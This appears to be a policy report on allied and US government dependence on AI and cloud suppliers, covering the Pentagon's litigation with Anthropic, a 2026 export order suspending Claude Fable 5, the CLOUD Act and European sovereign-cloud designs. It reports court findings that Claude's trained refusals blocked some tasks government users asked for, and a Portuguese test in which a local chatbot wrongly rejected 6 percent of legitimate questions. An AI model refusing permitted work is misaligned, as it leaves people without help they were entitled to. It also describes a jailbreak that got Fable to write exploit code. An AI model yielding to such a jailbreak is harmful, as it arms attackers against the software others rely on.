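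Anthropic depended on these decisions more than the Pentagon did. A developer can survive losing a large customer, but it can't serve anyone without computers. The cloud companies could keep much of the Pentagon's business, because a unit that gave up Claude could buy another developer's model on the same cloud.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case continued. Her order didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

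Much of Lin's decision concerned how much technical control Anthropic had over Claude once it was deployed. Michael had warned in his memo justifying the designation that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic also can't see what military users type. The government version of Claude includes a tool that scores the risk of each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its two limits on use, which were only promises in a contract.

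The government dropped its claim about a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings people can't fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic and feared the company would secretly alter a future model before delivering it. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could slip something unwanted into an update. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new Claude model, and it had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a change.

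Lin then found that the designation didn't fit section 3252. Congress wrote that law to deal with hidden sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law also requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures first, and nothing in the government's files showed that Hegseth had. He could have ended the contracts and bought from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do.

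Lin's most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. For two years the Pentagon had accepted the same limits, granted the company a top secret clearance and praised its product. Officials mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. Michael then complained in a memo that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press, and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" in a post. Lin also ruled that the government should have given the company a chance to respond before acting.

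The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban military suppliers from all business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she cleared some agencies that had taken no relevant action.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. As quoted by MeriTalk, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals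 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September 2026, those two judges upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Anthropic argued that because the list in section 4713 begins with "sabotage", it must refer to people with bad intentions. The majority disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow something. On that reading, a supplier that openly builds limits into its product can be a supply-chain risk, even if its motives are good.

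Katsas then said that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and to follow written principles, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". The majority was especially concerned about the effects of an unexpected refusal in combat. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its reference to "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

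Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The Pentagon needs those new versions because, according to the opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny, it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas also thought Hegseth could reasonably choose "a clean break" over a slow study of every use of Claude by every large contractor.

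The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. Anthropic had received the Pentagon's supporting documents on 19 March and argued its case by the time Hegseth confirmed the designation on 3 June, so it could no longer show that the late notice had harmed it. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

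Henderson thought the majority had misread the law. She concluded from neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" that "manipulate" covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, fears that ordinary licence terms could now count as security risks. The ruling could in principle apply to a cloud host too. Microsoft also restricts use by banning mass surveillance of civilians, and unlike Anthropic, it can stop a service that is already running. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding Microsoft was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. It would also have to do without Azure, and that probably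 protects Microsoft more than the law does.

### How far the rulings conflict

Both courts can be right about what the two laws mean, because section 3252 requires an "adversary" and section 4713 requires only a "person". The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with how Lin had read section 3252, the narrower law.

The courts also concentrated on different powers. Lin looked mainly at whether Anthropic could stop or alter a model already in service, and it couldn't. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to Anthropic's power over how Claude is trained and over the later versions the Pentagon will need. That focus is the better answer to Anthropic's point that it has no kill switch. A model that can't be changed after deployment won't shut itself down, but it may refuse a request that nobody thought to test, and for an officer in the middle of an operation that might be little different from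 a shutdown.

But that reasoning applies to every AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and control the next version. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic differed from the others in insisting on two limits that the Pentagon would not accept. Those limits were in the contract, and neither court cited evidence that Anthropic had secretly trained them into the military version.

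The courts contradict each other on why the Pentagon acted. Hegseth set a deadline for Anthropic to accept a contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. His complaints about arrogance and his attempt to ban all business with the company are much easier to explain as punishment, which supports Lin's view. He may well have had both motives, in which case the outcome depends on whether he would have gone as far if Anthropic had refused quietly.

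On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and excuses him from giving the advance notice Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the full court is willing to step in.

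The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November, and the court does not appear to have decided on a rehearing by early December. So the section 4713 designation still keeps Claude out of Pentagon contracts, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies.

### What it took to remove Claude

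Many civilian agencies cut off Claude within days of the president's order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed their steps. GSA, which runs a shared AI service for the government, suspended all of Anthropic's models the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked access immediately. The Treasury removed the models by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security told its staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. Switching off access is quick, and these dates don't show how long employees went without an equally good tool.

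The Pentagon needed more than the 180 days it had, partly because contractors had built Claude into other software. The contractors had to find every product that used the model, including tools bought from other companies, before they could adjust prompts or repeat tests.

Contractors had to start this work without knowing exactly what the ban covered. Trade associations supporting Anthropic told Lin's court that their members had suffered "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and that some would have to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon business. There is other evidence of disruption. One Anthropic partner, whose contract was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries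 about the designation.

Neither the Pentagon nor its contractors appear to have published what it cost them to replace Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Those estimates cover Anthropic's own losses, including business from customers who might be scared off, and give little indication of the cost of replacing Claude.

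For a rough estimate, suppose each of the invented agency's 40 applications needs one person-month of new prompts and testing, at $20,000 per person-month. Changing the model would then cost $800,000, or $2.4 million if each application needed three person-months, compared with about $14 million for changing the cloud host. The agency would also pay little to run the old and new models side by side, because most AI services charge by use. A team of ten could finish the work in four months at one person-month per application, or in a year at three.

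| | Changing the model | Changing the cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| Work on 40 applications | $0.8 million to $2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| Moving data and paying for two clouds | Little or nothing | $9.25 million |
| Total | About $0.8 million to $2.4 million | About $14 million |

The Pentagon also made this change under fairly good conditions. It chose the date, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. Claude kept working on classified networks throughout because the copies there could run without the company's cooperation. If a cloud host withdrew, its customers would lose the machines their models run on. Unless the contract guaranteed notice, they would have to find other machines before they could start adjusting their prompts.

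## 2018 to 2026: allied governments and the reach of US law

The Pentagon and Anthropic could take their dispute to courts with jurisdiction over both. A ministry in London or Paris that rents the same services is in a weaker position, because it depends on its supplier and on the US government, whose orders the supplier must obey.

US orders can force a company to hand over a customer's data or to stop serving that customer. The two kinds of order rest on different laws, and a defence against one may not work against the other.

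| | Access to data | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|
| Main US laws | The CLOUD Act and foreign intelligence law | Sanctions and export controls |
| Who decides | Usually a judge, at investigators' request | The president or a government department |
| What the customer loses | Secrecy, while the service carries on | The service, though its data may stay secret |
| When the customer finds out | Perhaps never | Immediately |
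| What would help | Encryption keys that the supplier doesn't hold | Machines and models that run without the supplier |

### What a CLOUD Act order requires

In 2013, American prosecutors in a drug case got a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that a US warrant didn't apply to data stored in Ireland, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. In March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress settled the question by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act.

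Under the CLOUD Act, a company must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever in the world the data is. Storing files in Frankfurt therefore protects them only if the American parent company can't get them from its German subsidiary.

The act binds communication and computing companies under the jurisdiction of US courts. These include all four hyperscalers and can include a European cloud company that does enough business in the United States. The act has no exemption for foreign government customers.

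Investigators still need a warrant to read the content of files or emails, and a US judge must first find probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a crime. They can get some other records, such as login times, with a lesser order. A court can also forbid the company to tell its customer about the demand. Since 2017 the Justice Department has advised prosecutors to ask an organisation for its own data before going to its cloud company, but a foreign ministry can't enforce that advice.

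The company can ask the court to cancel or narrow an order. The act gives it 14 days to do so if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and obeying would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge weighs the needs of the investigation against the other country's interests. To qualify, a government needs a special agreement with Washington, and by early 2024 only Britain and Australia had one in force. For a French or German ministry's data, the company would have to rely on older, vaguer principles about respect for foreign law.

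A European supplier that complies with a US order for data might face penalties at home. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court's order for personal data is normally enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. The supplier could then have to choose which law to break, and the customer can't be sure which it would choose.

AI services can add to the data a supplier holds. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A warrant could reach an official's prompts during that time, even if the ministry keeps its own files elsewhere.

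US intelligence agencies have separate authority under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A court approves the general procedures but not each target.

### How often it happens

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. Public bodies had entrusted French citizens' data to Microsoft through the state's central purchasing agency, and the senators asked whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass it to the US government without French approval. Carniaux said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. He added that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded and has to comply with valid ones.

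His answer alarmed many people in France, although he was only describing the law. Amazon's record is similar. AWS reports that since it began publishing the figure in 2020, no request has led it to give the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States.

Both statements come from companies that want to keep European customers, and secrecy rules limit what they can publish about intelligence requests. Still, the statements are specific enough that the companies would be embarrassed if they proved false. No hyperscaler appears to publish a count of US orders for allied governments' data. There are no known successful orders, which suggests that criminal warrants are a small risk for most ministries. This is much weaker evidence about espionage, where an agency would try hardest to leave no public trace.

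### The prosecutor's email

The best-known case of denied service before 2026 concerned the email account of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Khan over the court's investigations of Israel and of American personnel. The sanctions bar American companies from providing services to Khan without a licence, and violating them can be a crime.

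In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many European politicians took this as proof that Washington could silence an international court through its software supplier.

Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and it later told the New York Times that the decision had been made in consultation with the court. It didn't explain publicly who had turned the account off.

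The two accounts are compatible on the loss of service, because Khan could lose his email while the court kept its contract, but they differ on whether Microsoft acted alone. The court doesn't appear to have published its own version. When the US government sanctioned four of the court's judges that June, Microsoft left their accounts running and said it had changed its policy. The company evidently had some choice about how to apply the law. The court still decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

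Sanctions can also cover a whole country. American sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. An ally is very unlikely to face similar sanctions, but in June 2026 allies lost a service under a different law.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such use. Anthropic gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws before attackers find them.

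At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

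Customers who used Fable through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft lost it too, although Lutnick had written only to the developer. A government that had arranged to use Fable on all three clouds would have lost it on all of them at once, in a common-cause failure brought about by a legal order.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick said he feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and one of its hosts. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Using it, they got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

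David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks compared the result to a working "cyber weapon" and said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic refused and that the order was a last resort.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the flaws were minor and already known. It argued that nobody could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to every company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

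Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some of its own much weaker ones, and all of them could produce the same exploit code. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these findings, but they are precise, and officials could easily have checked them. The government has not published its own technical case. It might still have had reason to worry that a jailbreak found so soon after release would lead to worse ones.

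Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he declined to confirm a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a committee member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the centre whose researchers had apparently praised the safeguards.

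Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, because this kind of letter doesn't require their review. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no formal say in a decision that affected every ally.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls traditionally cover things that leave the country, such as chips, and technical knowledge that foreigners receive. To act quickly, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The department has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

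The letter to Anthropic cited two legal provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation aimed at military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used it to justify a ban on foreigners everywhere, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

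The more basic difficulty is that users receive only the model's replies, not the model itself. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The first of the government's two possible answers is that a chat with a model can count as an export because users can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. They ask it huge numbers of questions and train another model on its responses. But the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from them. Harvard Law Review argues that if this possibility doesn't make releasing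 a program an export, distillation shouldn't make a chat with a model one.

The other answer is that some of the model's replies might be controlled technology, for example if they explain how to build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein found this plausible three days after the order, before the letter was public. But the letter, which Bloomberg later published, restricted the models themselves rather than particular replies.

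The critics have the better legal argument, but no court appears to have ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

### What allied governments lost

Britain's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU had been about to get Mythos after weeks of negotiation but lost it within days of the offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

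TechSpot reported that the order also locked Britain's AI Security Institute, which checks these models for danger, out of systems it was evaluating. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had tested both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but she didn't mention an interruption.

Some accounts of the damage go further than the evidence. The Next Web described British hospitals and government researchers who had built Fable into their work and suddenly lost it. A few may have built it in, but Fable had been available for only three days. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) likewise write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, but they don't name any of those users. No ally has reported that the order stopped a military or intelligence operation.

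The practical loss was therefore probably small, though it would have been much larger had it come a year after release. Political leaders reacted mainly to the precedent. President Emmanuel Macron said that "we won't buy any models" from companies whose service could be switched off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that civil servants would get a tool based on models from the French company Mistral and that a French firm would replace Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Palantir responded that it had renewed its contract with the agency in late 2025 and that the contract was still fully in effect, Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*.

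Singapore's government was less worried, and its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that the most advanced models are useful for research and cybersecurity but account for a small part of demand, and that capable alternatives exist for most government work. The ministry plans to use several providers. That is sensible for office tasks, but if they are all American, they would still be subject to the same export law.

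In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis objects to calling the order a "kill switch" against Europe, since it may have reflected a real security concern and wasn't a deliberate attack on allies. He is probably right about the motive, given that Americans lost the models too. But a ministry that loses its AI service is equally affected whatever the motive, and the US government refused to exempt even its closest allies.

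### How access returned

Access came back in stages, and American organisations were first.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Selected US organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 30 June | US government lifts the controls | US government lifts the controls |
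| 1 July | The public worldwide, through Anthropic's own services | Selected US organisations, with talks under way about partners abroad |

Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft waited a little longer for Fable because Anthropic restored its own services first. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it had not given to the British institute before release, so allies also depend on the company's choices.

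To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained an extra filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to future models and quick warnings about misuse. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Lutnick, in his letter lifting the controls, reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

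The US government may not need a formal order next time. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that route. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. An ally left out of such a group has no order to challenge in court and may not know why it was excluded.

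### How exposed the British public sector is

The most detailed figures on an ally's dependence come from Britain. The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (2026) cites an analysis by the trade magazine Computer Weekly, according to which 95 percent of central and local public bodies spent money on hyperscale cloud services in 2023/24. Including software that runs on those clouds, the share was 99 percent of more than 1,100 organisations. They spent £17.7 billion with large technology suppliers, of which £9.9 billion went to hyperscalers or their resellers. The Ministry of Defence was the biggest spender, at £1.09 billion.

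These figures measure how common the suppliers are, not how much harm losing them would do. A council that pays a few hundred pounds to host a web page counts the same in the 95 percent as a ministry that runs its payroll on Azure. Spending is a slightly better guide, but an expensive archive can matter less than a cheap login system. To measure that harm, someone would have to ask each body which services would stop, how soon, and what staff could do instead.

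A second survey, Computer Weekly's *Data dive*, looked at the public internet records of 19 government departments and 10 councils. These records show who handles an organisation's email, who hosts its websites and which outside services it has authorised. The magazine found that 28 of the 29 bodies were exposed to US jurisdiction.

Dependence looks smaller in the same data when individual systems are counted. Of 2,823 connections, 1,894 led to infrastructure that the government runs itself, and only 867, or 31 percent, led to Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The three companies dominate only among outside suppliers. A connection can also be trivial, such as a line of text proving to Google that a department owns its web address.

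The survey's "entanglement score" is also a poor measure of dependence. It divides the number of different supplier connections by the total, so a body that relies heavily on one company can score well. The Department for Transport ranked among the least entangled, although 79 percent of its visible systems were on Google Cloud. A US order to Google could affect it far more than it would affect a department with a worse score.

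Neither survey identifies which bodies use AI or what they use it for. Public internet records can't show what runs on an isolated secret network. The Ministry of Defence's £1.09 billion doesn't measure how much of its sensitive work would stop if an American supplier had to withdraw.

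## 2025 and 2026: sovereign clouds, government-owned machines and open weights

A government can reduce its exposure to American suppliers and American law without giving up cloud computing or large AI models. Companies sell many of the products for this as "sovereign clouds", a loose term for cloud services that reduce a foreign company's or government's power over the customer. Jarnecki notes that neither the EU nor NATO has a common definition of the term. The designs also protect against different dangers.

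### Five designs

The cheapest design is an ordinary hyperscale service that stores the data locally and leaves the encryption keys with the customer. If an American court demands the files, the company can hand over only encrypted copies. The keys then become a target, and Brackett points out that if a local partner holds them, the customer also depends on that partner's security. Local storage also doesn't protect functions that can't stay in the country, such as software updates.

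Amazon went further with the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. German subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the EU, and it has its own login and billing systems. AWS designed it to keep working if it lost contact with the rest of the company, and the European staff have a copy of the source code they would need to maintain it. But Amazon owns the subsidiaries, and Jarnecki says a subsidiary's protection against a CLOUD Act order depends on the controls between it and its parent company.

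In France, local firms run the American software themselves. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud and office products, and S3NS, controlled by Thales, offers Google's cloud. Each French firm holds the data and operates the machines, so Microsoft or Google should be unable to hand over the data or switch off the service. Both firms still depend on their American partners for new features and security fixes.

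For classified work, a large cloud company can install air-gapped equipment on government premises. The German armed forces' IT company chose such a system from Google in May 2025, and NATO's communications agency ordered the same product that November for an analysis and training centre. The system can run Google's Gemini models, and Google can't shut it down remotely. But someone has to carry in every update, and an export order could stop those deliveries.

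The most independent option is a domestic supplier or a government-owned data centre, because no American cloud company is involved. Most of the AI chips will still be American designs, though, and smaller operators can be less reliable. In 2021 a fire at a site with no automatic extinguishing system, run by the French company OVH, destroyed one data centre and damaged others, and customers permanently lost data.

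| Design | Foreign data orders | Remote shut-off | Loss of updates | Outages | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local storage, customer's keys | Protects stored files but not data in use | No protection | No protection | Same as the ordinary cloud, with fewer places to move work | Nearly all, unless a government restricts them |
| Hyperscaler's regional company | Partial, because the parent may still have control | Partial; it can run alone | Partial; staff have the source code | Separate systems, but the same software flaws | Some, often later |
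| Local firm running American software | Strong, if the partner has no access | Strong | Weak | Same software flaws, smaller operator | Those the partner supplies |
| Air-gapped equipment on government premises | Strong | Strong | Weak | Safe from faults elsewhere, but little spare capacity | Those the supplier will deliver |
| Domestic supplier or government centre | Strong, unless the supplier also does business in the United States | Strong | Good for software it controls, weak for chips | Depends on the operator | Mostly open-weight models |

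These ratings are based on how the clouds are designed. No supplier appears to have published a test in which it cut one off from its American parent or partner.

A cloud that stopped receiving updates might run normally for weeks. But attackers now exploit many new flaws within days, so a system connected to the internet would soon become unsafe. An air-gapped system could stay safe for longer.

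None of the designs guarantees access to a particular American model. The June 2026 export order applied to the developer, so a regional subsidiary offering Fable would have lost it along with everyone else. An air-gapped system could have kept running a copy it already had, although the developer might not have been allowed to support it.

### Protecting data while a model uses it

Encryption at rest scrambles files on a disk. A model can't summarise a scrambled report, because it works on numbers that represent the actual words. The system has to decrypt the text first, and while the model is working, the report, the prompt and the unfinished answer are readable in the machine's memory. An engineer with full control of the machine could copy them, and a court could order the company to do so. Computing directly on encrypted data is possible, but far too slow for large models.

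Confidential computing closes much of this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts its contents with a key that never leaves the chip. The host's administrators see only scrambled data there. The customer also needs proof that the protection is working, and gets it in four steps:

1. The processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a key that the chip maker built in.
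2. The customer's own key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the customer approved.
3. If they match, the server sends the decryption key directly into the protected area.
4. The model reads the data there and encrypts its answer before sending it out.

If someone had altered the software, the fingerprint would be different and the server would withhold the key.

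The customer still has to trust the chip maker, which is usually American, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such chips. The customer must also be able to inspect the approved software, because a program that copies every prompt into an ordinary log would undo the protection. The host can still turn off the machine. In December 2025, Brackett considered the necessary hardware and software neither widely available nor cost-effective.

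The same technique can protect a developer's model weights from its customer. A company that fears theft might agree to put its weights on a ministry's machines if the weights stay encrypted outside the processor.

### The French rules and the European proposal

France's cybersecurity agency certifies cloud services under a scheme called SecNumCloud, which applies to government agencies and what Brackett calls "operators of national importance". Since 2022 the scheme has required suppliers to have their headquarters in the EU and keep customers' data there. No single non-European shareholder may own more than 24 percent of a supplier, and all non-European shareholders together may own no more than 39 percent. The rules are much stricter about who runs a service than about who writes its code. AWS can't qualify with a subsidiary it owns outright, but S3NS qualified in December 2025 with a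 service built on Google's software.

France and its supporters tried to put similar requirements into an EU-wide security certificate for cloud services. Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden opposed the requirements, and the attempt had failed by December 2025.

In October 2025, the European Commission began grading bidders for its own cloud contracts against eight sovereignty objectives. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the American export order, it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would create four "assurance levels" for services that public bodies buy. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a company could operate in the EU without reaching any of these levels, but public customers might require a particular one.

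| Level | Main conditions | Could an American hyperscaler qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Established in the EU, data kept there, basic security, openness about subcontractors | Yes, through a European subsidiary |
| 2 | Evidence of independence from non-EU countries and openness about the software supply chain | Probably, with a suitable "sovereign" arrangement |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship rules for staff | Only if the Commission recognises the United States |
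| 4 | No exceptions for other countries, a high-grade European security certificate, and control of all software | No |

Recognition at level 3 would require that the other country be unable to force an interruption of service or prevent the supplier from providing cutting-edge technology, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The United States did something very close to that with Fable. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach".

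Level 4 goes beyond the French rules. The supplier must show that nobody outside the EU has effective control over how its software develops, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). S3NS could hardly meet that condition while Google writes its software. Level 4 also requires a European cloud security certificate, which member states had spent years arguing over. Defence would be in the most critical category, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

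The proposal has critics on both sides. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, presents the objection of CCIA, the technology trade association. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the campaign group Open Future, argues that the proposal would mostly preserve the status quo. Only activities that help to preserve "public order" could require more than level 1, so about 70 percent of public-sector activity would stay at level 1. Because the assessment leaves out hardware, even a level 4 service could run entirely on American chips.

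Brackett objects to judging suppliers by nationality at all, arguing that nationality is easy to check but reveals little about how well a company protects its customers, and that judging by it encourages firms to set up proxies and complicated legal structures. That is a good argument when the danger is a hacker, but nationality matters a great deal when the danger is an order from a foreign government, because it largely determines whose orders the supplier must obey.

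None of this was law by late November 2026. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS) still listed the act as legislation in progress on 18 November in its *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). A draft report in Parliament would extend mandatory requirements to private operators of critical services, and the telecoms association Connect Europe urged caution about this, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. The draft's advantages for European suppliers might not survive into the final text, according to LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026).

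### A small model on a public agency's own machines

The best public test of running a government-style AI service without a cloud company comes from Portugal. The government's website, gov.pt, has a chatbot from a large technology company that answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative they built at the University of Lisbon with the agency responsible for the website.

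Their system first checks whether a question is about public services. If it is, a search program finds up to three relevant pages from the website and passes them to the model with the question. The model is Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 with extra training in Portuguese. The researchers compressed each of its 70 billion weights to four bits, which let the model run in about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory.

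They wrote 146 questions and a longer, chattier version of each. Another AI model compared every reply with a reference answer, mostly taken from the website, and scored the similarity from 0 to 5.

| System | Short questions | Longer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with search | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Commercial gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without search | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Gervásio 8B with search | 2.84 | 2.70 |

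The local system was about as good as the commercial one. It declined 60 of 61 questions that a public chatbot shouldn't answer, such as requests for a medical diagnosis, while the commercial chatbot declined all 61. The local system's main fault was that it wrongly rejected 6 percent of the legitimate questions as off-topic.

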